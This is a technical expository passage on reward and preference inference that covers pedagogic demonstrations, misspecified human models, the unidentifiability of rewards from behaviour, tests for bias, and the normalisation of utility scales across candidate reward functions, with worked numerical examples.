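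They also compared the two kinds of behaviour in a simulated navigation task on a grid, where the reward at each spot depended on either 3 or 10 features. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the task while it learned, and then the robot started from a random spot and steered itself. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to visit a mixture of features closer to what the robot would expect to see under the true reward function. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the peak was. In the paper's illustration, the instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

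Across 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, the robot did better on all three of the researchers' measures after instructive demonstrations (all F > 962, p < .0001). One measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true reward function. Teaching helped even though the robot used a standard inference method that treats every demonstration as an expert's. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same path.

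The demonstrators in that experiment were algorithms. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analysed data from 60 people whom Ho and colleagues had recruited online for an earlier study. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points per tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn money for the learner's points. Participants with a learner to teach were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which makes little sense as a way to reach the goal.

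### A literal reading can lock the person out

People who teach pose a problem for an assistant that takes their actions at face value. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building game to show how serious this problem can get. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left. The person places the next one and the robot places the last. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

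The literal robot assumes that she places her block as she would if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to place it at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she could start with either placement, so the robot gives each a probability of one half. Suppose that the robot's belief in the wide shape is b and she places her block at the side. Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the wide shape = b × 1 ÷ ( b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2 ) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

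That is the highest belief she can produce, because the calculation already assumes that she is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to 33%. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

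The robot's candidates include the right shape, and its arithmetic is correct. But it wrongly assumes that the person chose her placement without considering how the robot would respond.

Now suppose she does consider this and expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes. With a prior of 20% and the robot's own β set to 1, the robot would follow a side block with another side block about 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block only 12% of the time. If she wants the tall shape, starting on top earns an average of 1.76 points and starting at the side earns 1.32. If she wants the wide shape, starting at the side earns 0.68 and starting on top loses 0.24. So she has a reason to start on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one.

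A robot that expects this reasoning can take a block placed on the side as a signal that she wants the wide shape. As her rationality increases without limit, the probability the robot assigns to the wide shape approaches 100%, given any prior above zero. The signal has no downside, since someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that under certain conditions this solution does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Each goal must have its own signal, so an action that is best for signalling one goal cannot also be best for signalling another. Three shapes with only two placements would not meet this condition. Signalling must also carry no penalty for the person, and the person and the robot must share the same starting belief and follow the same chain of reasoning.

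The proof also takes the person's rationality to its limit, and this matters in practice. In the 20% example, if her β is 5, a side block raises the signal-reading robot's belief in the wide shape to 71%. If her β is 1, the belief reaches only 31% and the robot builds the tall shape anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by computing beliefs in this two-shape game over a range of priors and levels of rationality, but they didn't test the method with people.

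### When the assistant expects a teacher

People may also place a block without meaning anything by it. If someone wants the tall shape and doesn't think about what the robot will infer, she will start at the side half the time. In those cases, the signal-reading robot will build the wide shape.

Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% want the tall one, that the robot knows this, and that everyone is perfectly rational about the blocks themselves. The robot finishes the right shape this often:

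| | She teaches | She acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads her action as a signal | 100% | 60% |
| Robot reads her action literally | 80% | 80% |

The 60% consists of everyone who wants the wide shape and half of those who want the tall one. The literal robot gets 80% either way because it always builds the tall shape.

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these four results holds in any game where the person and the robot receive the same payoff. The signal-reading robot is the best partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a non-teacher does. The literal robot is the best partner for a non-teacher, so it does at least as well with her as the signal-reading robot does. Wrongly expecting a teacher is therefore never better than wrongly expecting a non-teacher.

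The proof doesn't settle which robot to build, because that depends on how many people teach. In the block game, the signal-reading robot does better overall if more than half of them do. But Milli and Dragan's data suggest that paying people to teach doesn't make it a safe choice. The signal-reading robot inferred the reward function slightly less accurately than the literal one even from participants who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. With participants who weren't teaching, it did significantly worse than the literal robot did with those who were.

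Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model better described 89.7% of participants who had no one to teach, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the signal-reading robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That accuracy would still have been higher than the literal robot's, so real participants must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

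The obvious repair is a more accurate model of how people teach. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. It predicted participants' actions far better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also give a small example in which better prediction makes inference worse. Suppose the data contain three actions by people who want A and six by people who want B:

- People who want A took action 1 twice and action 2 once.
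- People who want B took action 2 twice and action 3 four times.

Actions 1 and 3 reveal the person's goal, so only action 2 is hard to interpret. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives action 2 a probability of 1/3 under both goals, so a robot that starts with a 50% belief in each goal stays there after seeing it. Another model wrongly gives action 2 a probability of 2/3 for people who want B. The recorded actions are a quarter as likely under this model, but it raises the belief in B to 2/3 after action 2, and B was correct in two cases out of three. The exact model gives all nine correct goals a combined probability of 12.5%, and the other gives them 14.8%. This difference arises because the robot starts from an even belief although B is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the exact model would do as well as the other. If a robot has neither an exact model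 nor the right prior, better predictions of actions may not lead to better inferences about goals.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this criticism that a signal-reading robot is more responsive to the person, however accurate its model of her is. The block game partly supports them. People who get the wrong shape from the signal-reading robot could have avoided it by starting on top, whereas people who want the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot whatever they do. This only helps someone who knows how the robot will interpret her actions. Milli and Dragan ran their robots on routes that people had already recorded, so participants had no chance to find out. Someone who uses a household robot every day might learn the convention quickly, but neither paper tests this.

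### Options the person never considered

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over every action that the person could have taken. The assistant sees the action she chose but usually has to guess the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was also on the shelf, but she never noticed it because its packaging was dull.

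Suppose the flashy packet is worth 2 points more than the plain one under one candidate and 2 points less under the other, and β is 1. A robot that thinks she compared both packets gives her choice of the flashy one a probability of 88% under the first candidate and 12% under the second. If it starts out 50% confident in each candidate, it becomes 88% confident that she prefers the flashy packet. If it knew that she had seen only one packet, her choice would have a probability of 100% under both candidates, and its confidence would stay at 50%.

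Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error in four grids containing patches of lava. The simulated person chose the best route from the set available to her, and the robot inferred her preferences as if she had chosen from a different set. They ran 24 cases of each kind and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so a negative loss means the error helped.

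| Robot's list of her options | Was the best route available to her? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes extra options | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most of the mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The 2.059 in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7. In that row, the route she chose can be the worst on the robot's list. For example, she might have only two routes, both long and full of lava, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that she wants long routes through lava.

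The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the robot's list with her real options turns any loss into an equal gain, as long as the swap wouldn't change what she chooses. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. That average doesn't help a person whose assistant has made one of the harmful errors.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards a long list of options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But they drew most of their lists at random, and their two more realistic examples show that a long list can do harm. In one, the robot goes wrong by including a packet of peanuts that the shopper hadn't noticed. In the other, the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end point to her. The robot assumes that she also considered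 and rejected a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and it loses 0.666 as a result. A long list may still be the safer default, but the assistant would do better to ask the person what she had noticed.

### Whether small errors stay small

No model of how people act will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads an AI to infer slightly wrong preferences or very wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the true ones.

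Their negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like a position on a slider. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, they can construct a person who stays within that limit but whose preferences the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error in θ more than half the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone sets a slider between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she prefers low or high positions. She actually prefers low ones, but a quirk makes her a billion times more likely to choose a position in one tiny interval at the top than the robot's model assumes. If the interval is narrow enough, she still almost never chooses a position in it, so the model is nearly right overall. But if the robot observes her only once and she chooses a position in that interval, it concludes that she prefers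 high positions. They think this is unlikely in practice, since the quirk would have to affect the exact choice that the robot happened to observe.

Their positive result rules out such quirks by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, once an increase in θ has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. When the condition holds for both the real person and the model,

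average squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the logarithm curves. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the error. The condition can fail even in simple cases, however. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it. They also assume that a correct model would identify a single θ, although in general several could fit the same behaviour.

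The bound can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for a person who discounts future rewards more steeply than the robot assumes. In one of their grids, with five actions and a top reward of 3, the limit exceeds 1,000 when the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.93. But the robot is estimating a reward between 1 and 4, so its squared error can't exceed 9 even without the bound.

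Their experiments are more reassuring. In three grids and three versions of the game Lunar Lander, they simulated people who overestimated their control, discounted the future too steeply or were still learning the game. Smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The robot's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers gradually shifted its model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. However, the robot had to infer only one number, and the "real" behaviour in the test came from a single program trained to imitate all 10 players.

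Skalse and Abate study which errors in a robot's model of how a person acts are harmless, whatever their size. They assume the robot has unlimited data and finds a reward function that, under its model, exactly explains the person's behaviour. They count an error as harmless if this reward function always ranks courses of action in the same order as the person's true one or, by a looser standard, if the two always share the same best courses of action. They prove that an error is harmless only when the person's real behaviour is what the robot's model would predict for some reward function equivalent to the true one.

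A wrong β passes this test. If the person is twice as consistent as the robot assumes, the robot infers rewards that are twice as large but in the same order. β did change the booking in the flight example, but there the assistant had seen only one choice and had only two candidate reward functions, whose scales it couldn't adjust.

A model with the wrong discount factor can fail the test. If a person's discount factor is 0.7, a reward of 3 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.08 to her now, and a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.49, so she takes the nearer one. A robot that assumes she chooses perfectly with a discount factor of 0.98 concludes that the distant reward is less than about 1.2 times the nearer one. It therefore ranks the route to the nearer reward higher, although at a discount factor of 0.98 the true rewards make the other route better. Seeing her make the same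 choice a thousand times won't correct this error.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that mistakes in the model of how a person acts can do more damage than the person's irrationality itself. The study simulated people with various biases in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. One robot knew which bias the person had, and another always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between biases. A bias sometimes made preferences easier to infer if the robot knew about it.

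Knowing about a bias can also change which evidence an assistant should look for. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, considers people who expect to be tempted and limit their options in advance, for example by choosing a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. A robot that models them as rational and ignores temptation can't recover the preferences they had beforehand, because a person without temptation would never need to limit her options. Milli instead models people as anticipating temptation, and gives an algorithm that learns those earlier preferences by asking them to compare whole menus.

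## What behaviour cannot reveal

Different preferences can produce exactly the same behaviour. An assistant may therefore be unable to work out what a person wants even if it has the right candidate preferences, a correct model of how she acts and unlimited time to watch her. The assistant has made no mistake, and more evidence of the same kind won't help. The ambiguity is harmless as long as all the remaining candidates imply the same action, but they often imply different ones.

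### Different rewards, same choices

If nothing mattered to Alice, every action would be a best action. A reward function that is the same everywhere therefore fits anything a perfectly rational person does. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) mention this in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* as one reason why inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer. The Boltzmann model rules out a constant reward function unless Alice chooses uniformly at random, but it still leaves more than one possible explanation of her behaviour.

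Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones. One family comes from potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Alice gets 10 points for arriving at the office, γ is 1 so that delay doesn't matter, and the bus stop has a potential of 4 while home and the office have a potential of 0. The shaped reward function gives her 4 points for reaching the stop and 6 for going on to the office, and takes 4 away if she turns back. Every route from home to the office still adds up to 10, and walking to the stop and back still adds up to 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the general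 reason. Choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, and shaping shifts all the values at a given state by the same amount.

An assistant that adopted either reward function would serve Alice equally well, even in another town. Other changes to a reward function look harmless but can alter which route is best. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want, points out that adding 1 point to every step makes no difference if all trips have the same number of steps, but otherwise favours routes with more steps.

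### When the assistant acts somewhere new

Suppose Alice chooses between a train, which is worth 6 points to her, and a flight that is late half the time. If she likes punctuality, the flight is worth 10 points when it is on time and 0 when it is late. If she likes delays, it is worth 4 points when it is on time and 6 when it is late. Either way, the flight is worth 5 points on average, so she takes the train, and an observer cannot tell from her choices, however many are recorded, which preference she has.

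Then the airline improves, and only one flight in ten is late. The flight is now worth 9 to the punctual Alice and 4.2 to the delay-loving Alice, so the assistant should book the flight for the punctual Alice and the train for the delay-loving one.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. They prove that wherever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average reward. But if the assistant stays in the environment where it watched her and only needs a best course of action there, most of the ambiguity is harmless.

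The theorem requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even if a designer makes the reward depend only on the current state and action, behaviour cannot distinguish that reward from shaped versions of it, however rich the data. The shaping term then contains an average over next states, so it also changes when the transition probabilities change.

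Most people would immediately dismiss the idea that Alice enjoys delays, since hardly anyone does. A designer can put this general knowledge about people into the prior, but the assistant can't extract it from Alice's trips.

### More environments and other kinds of evidence

Watching Alice choose after the airline has improved would soon distinguish the two candidates. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that if an experimenter can give the environment any transition probabilities, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy demanded. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that experts who share a reward function reveal it, up to an added constant, if they act in two sufficiently different environments. A milder condition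 suffices if the assistant only needs to act well in other environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds algorithms for choosing which environments to use, with guarantees on the number of demonstrations.

An assistant can also create the environments itself. Kleine Büning and colleagues tested this in a seven-by-seven maze where a simulated person steers a cart towards three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, whose locations only she knows. The assistant can unlock two doors at each step, and it gives her a new maze in each round by announcing which doors it will open. It learned much more from new mazes than from further runs through the same one, including when the person made Boltzmann errors and the assistant didn't know her β.

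Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that, for any reward function, some environment exists in which a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits only that function and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by a constant. Because the environment depends on the reward function, the assistant needs a guess first, which it can then check in a single round. The result also assumes that the assistant can create any environment, which they call a very strong assumption. A flight-booking assistant, for example, can't make an airline punctual to see what Alice does.

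The assistant could ask Alice to compare an on-time flight with a late one, and her answer would show which of the two Alices she is. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons are more informative when people make mistakes. If Alice never errs, her choice of a taxi over a bus shows that she prefers the taxi, but not by how much. If she errs as the Boltzmann formula predicts with β = 1, and picks the taxi 88% of the time, the taxi must be worth 2 points more. Given unlimited repetitions of such comparisons between stretches of behaviour of every kind, and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly, the assistant could recover the reward for everything that can actually happen.

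### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

All these results assume that the assistant has a correct behaviour model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. The assistant has to infer both. To make this easier, the paper assumes the assistant knows what she would do in every possible situation.

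Take a woman who sets her alarm for six every night and sleeps until seven. At least five explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be up at six | Sensibly in the evening, but in the morning she gives in to tiredness |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
| To do anything except what she does | She always takes the worst action |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
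| Not to be up at six | She acts as someone with the opposite wish would |

In the rational explanation, she gets 1 point for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, like the utility function that fits any history by giving it a score of 1. The anti-rational explanation reverses the sign of every reward and has her pick the lowest, so the two reversals cancel. The last row applies the same two reversals to the common-sense explanation in the first row. In symbols, the planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat that function's negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R).

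The indifferent planner in the fourth row ignores its reward function, so pairing it with any reward function gives the same prediction. Her behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. An assistant that accepts the first row might move her alarm clock across the room, which would make an already ideal morning worse if the second row is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how large a loss this ignorance can cause. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible loss. Observing her in more environments helped with the late flights, but it doesn't help here because the assistant already knows what she would do in all of them.

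### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face the same difficulty whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

Suppose the shortest program for everything the woman would do is 1,000,000 bits long, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits. No explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction to it would give a program for her behaviour shorter than the shortest one. The indifferent explanation consists of the program for her behaviour and a short note that she wants nothing, perhaps 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the minimum. The rational and anti-rational explanations are about as short.

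The common-sense explanation probably needs more bits, since it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of her biases would have to include how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details take another 10,000 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit gives the common-sense explanation almost no probability.

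Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations of a person's behaviour are close to the shortest possible, provided that the programming language has a short way to express operations such as reversing a sign. They only conjecture that the common-sense explanation is much longer. Part of their evidence is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, so a person's behaviour alone can't determine which judgement to use.

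The conjecture could be wrong, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have to contain something like her goals. Even then, simplicity would at best produce a tie, because the degenerate explanations and the reversed version of the common-sense one would still be about as short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, at least against the indifferent explanation, which runs as fast as the program for her behaviour.

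### Which changes of mind are mistakes

How the assistant splits behaviour into wants and mistakes can also determine what it counts as manipulation. Suppose it is in a room with a woman who values having the window closed at 2 and open at 1. If it shows her a video about mountain climbing, she'll think about fresh air, open the window and value that at 4. If it gets her to look up the local pollution, she'll take fright and value the closed window at 3. At least three theories fit:

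- She makes no mistakes, and all four values are correct. The assistant should show her the video.
- The video and the pollution figures distort her judgement. The assistant should leave the window closed.
- Her behaviour has nothing to do with what she wants from the window, and she would really be better off with it open. The assistant should open it.

If she makes no mistakes, she cannot be manipulated, because whatever she comes to prefer is right. Most people would choose the theory that the video distorts her judgement, but what she does about the window is equally consistent with the other theories.

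Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. He gives the AI unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks only for a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers even this problem wide open. He argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate her. To do better than she does, the AI must know which parts of her behaviour to discard. He calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair" because making predictions more accurate doesn't help identify those parts.

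Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act approximately rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city. Booking Alice's flights seems closer to driving, so the approach may work there too.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour alone, because people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest that a few of them might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

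Designers already rely on assumptions of this sort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) learns from several imperfect people by assigning each a declared level of suboptimality. Each person's behaviour can then rule out some reward functions, and with enough variety the method doesn't need anyone who is close to optimal. But someone has to declare how far each person falls short, and behaviour can't settle that.

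In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot directs a person's attention to features that her demonstrations left unclear, asks for new demonstrations, and assumes she is more attentive when giving them. That seems sensible for a robot arm. But the climbing video also directs a woman's attention to something she had neglected, and an assistant that always trusted the more attentive choice would conclude that she wants the window open.

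Another way to avoid writing down a behaviour model is to learn from cases where the true rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with those rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The system scored close to the maximum on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method requires people to behave later in the same kinds of ways as they did in the training examples. It also needs true rewards to learn from, which are available in a game because the experimenter sets them, but which nobody can supply for how Alice should spend the next ten years.

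Asking the woman with the alarm clock whether she wants to be up at six helps only if the assistant assumes that people mostly mean what they say. If she says yes, the assistant can then discard the idea that she wants to do exactly what she does. Without that assumption, her answer is just another action, and someone who always does the worst thing by her own standards would also say the opposite of what she wants. Even honest answers can vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so the designer has to decide which answer counts.

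The assistant might instead look at how she reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and he is betting as if he had four tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her action fits both. If Alice were a computer program, anyone who read the code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the human brain has no named variables.

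### Testing a person for bias

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an assistant could use experiments to find out if a person is biased. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results as she perceives them. The assistant sees only her choices.

Suppose a diner recognises only half of her good meals and mistakes the rest for bad ones. Restaurants that are good 80% and 60% of the time then seem to her to be good 40% and 30% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased diner in a town where those lower figures are true. Biechy and colleagues prove that an assistant cannot distinguish the two cases from her choices alone, however many it observes. In their simulations with up to 800 choices, the classifiers they trained did no better than chance. These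 results assume that the assistant cannot see how the meals turned out, since that information would let it tell the two diners apart.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect. Someone with this bias tends to overlook bad meals at a restaurant she expects to be good. If the assistant makes sure that every visit there goes badly, an unbiased diner soon stops going, while a biased one keeps returning. In simulation, starting from even odds, it took 16 rounds to tell them apart about 95% of the time if the assistant also chose the restaurant, and 27 if the diner chose. The same test cannot identify the diner who misses half her good meals, because she recognises bad meals as well as anyone.

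The test also works only because the assistant considers just two kinds of diner, both of whom want good meals. It can't rule out an indifferent or anti-rational diner, because those explanations already fit whatever she would do during the test. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real life, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes to test a person. They also warn that someone who persists may be right. A diner who keeps going back after a run of bad meals might know that the usual chef is away until Monday.

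## Averaging over candidates measured on different scales

An assistant may have the right candidates, a correct behaviour model and sensible probabilities, but its average will also depend on the scale used for each candidate, which none of these determines. To weigh a gain under one candidate against a loss under another, the assistant has to measure both in the same units. But each candidate's units are arbitrary, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. Boutilier (2003) calls the average "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to exactly how the designer represents each utility function.

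The person's choices can show how she trades paperclips against staples, but they can't show how to compare a point under one candidate with a point under another. At most one candidate describes her, so she never trades one kind of point for the other.

### The same preferences, three different batches

Suppose that in the office-supply game θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and the assistant has to act before the person has made anything. As before, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. This formula comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but they let θ run from 0 to 1 and don't make the calculation given here. The average θ is 0.5, so 50 of each item are worth 50 on average, 90 of either item alone are worth 45, and the assistant makes the mixed batch.

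Now divide each candidate's reward by (1 − θ). A staple is then worth 1 point under every candidate, and a paperclip is worth θ/(1 − θ). No candidate's preferences have changed, even over gambles. But the average value of a paperclip is now

(1 ÷ 0.8) × ∫ θ/(1 − θ) dθ, from 0.1 to 0.9 = (ln 9 ÷ 0.8) − 1 ≈ 1.75

and the assistant makes 90 paperclips. If the designer divides by θ instead, it makes 90 staples.

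| Each candidate's reward | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| θp + (1 − θ)q | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| The same, divided by (1 − θ) | 90 | 137 | 157 |
| The same, divided by θ | 157 | 137 | 90 |

With staples fixed at 1 point, a paperclip is worth 9 points at θ = 0.9 and a ninth of a point at θ = 0.1. The two candidates are mirror images, but the average value of a paperclip across them is about 4.6 points. The average also depends heavily on the most extreme candidates. If θ can range from 0.01 to 0.99, a paperclip is worth 3.7 points on average, and over the full range from 0 to 1 the average is infinite.

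The rule that the assistant should act on the mean θ works only for the original formula. After the division by (1 − θ), the best batch is the one that suits a person with θ of about 0.64, although the assistant's belief about θ has not changed.

The Boltzmann model ties utilities to how consistently the person chooses, which can be observed, but consistency alone doesn't determine their scale. In the formula that Skalse and colleagues use, β, which represents how carefully the person chooses, multiplies the differences in value between actions. A very consistent person may therefore care a lot or may just be careful. A designer can put the candidates on a common scale by using one β for all of them, but this assumes that the person would be equally careful whatever she wanted.

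### Putting the candidates on a common scale

Philosophers face the same difficulty when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing, with total utilitarianism, which values the sum. Suppose we set the scales so that both theories give the same values to worlds containing one person. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism then determines the answer to almost every question that affects the size of the population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we match the values at worlds with 10^100 people instead, average utilitarianism determines almost everything. MacAskill and his co-authors want a scale that gives equally probable theories equal influence.

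The methods they compare divide each utility function by some measure of its size, s(θ). An assistant would then choose the option a with the highest value of

Σ b(θ) · U_θ(a) ÷ s(θ)

where b(θ) is its belief in each candidate. The size could be the range (the best option's value minus the worst's) or the standard deviation of the values, which amounts to giving every candidate the same variance. Some engineers use the value of the best achievable policy. *MORAL* (2022), for example, describes a system that combines several learned reward functions and divides each by the absolute value of the return that its own trained policy earns.

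When θ is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, all three methods choose 50 paperclips and 50 staples. This mixed batch averages 0.71 of the range when measured from each candidate's worst option, against 0.47 for 90 of either item. It averages 0.36 standard deviations above the mean, against 0.18 below, and 0.81 of the best achievable value, against 0.73. The methods agree because the example is symmetric, so any scale that treats paperclips and staples alike would choose the mixed batch.

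The methods can give different results when the assistant considers one value of θ more likely than another. Suppose it believes θ is 0.9 with probability two thirds and 0.45 with probability one third. At θ = 0.9, the three batches (90 staples, 50 of each, 90 paperclips) are worth 9, 50 and 81. At θ = 0.45 they are worth 49.5, 50 and 40.5.

| Size s(θ) | At θ = 0.9 | At θ = 0.45 | Batch chosen |
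|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rescaling) | 1 | 1 | 90 paperclips |
| Range: max U − min U | 72 | 9.5 | 50 of each |
| Standard deviation: √(mean of (U − mean U)²) | 29.5 | 4.4 | 50 of each |
| Best achievable value: absolute value of max U | 81 | 50 | 90 paperclips |
| Best minus average: max U − mean U | 34.3 | 3.3 | 50 of each |

Someone with θ = 0.45 hardly minds which batch she gets. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation magnifies her weak preferences until they count about as much as the strong preferences of someone with θ = 0.9.

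### What is wrong with each method

The best achievable value depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 40 from all three values at θ = 0.45 leaves the preferences unchanged, but the best value falls from 50 to 10, and the assistant switches from 90 paperclips to 50 of each. This may not matter when zero has a natural meaning, such as owning no office supplies, but a learned reward function often has no natural zero.

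Subtracting the average first, as in the last row of the table, removes that problem. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong says he finds this version most appealing because an agent's job is to raise the outcome from what a random policy would achieve to the best possible. His follow-up, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, adds that the difference between the two is how much utility an agent completely ignorant of its own utility function would give up to discover that function.

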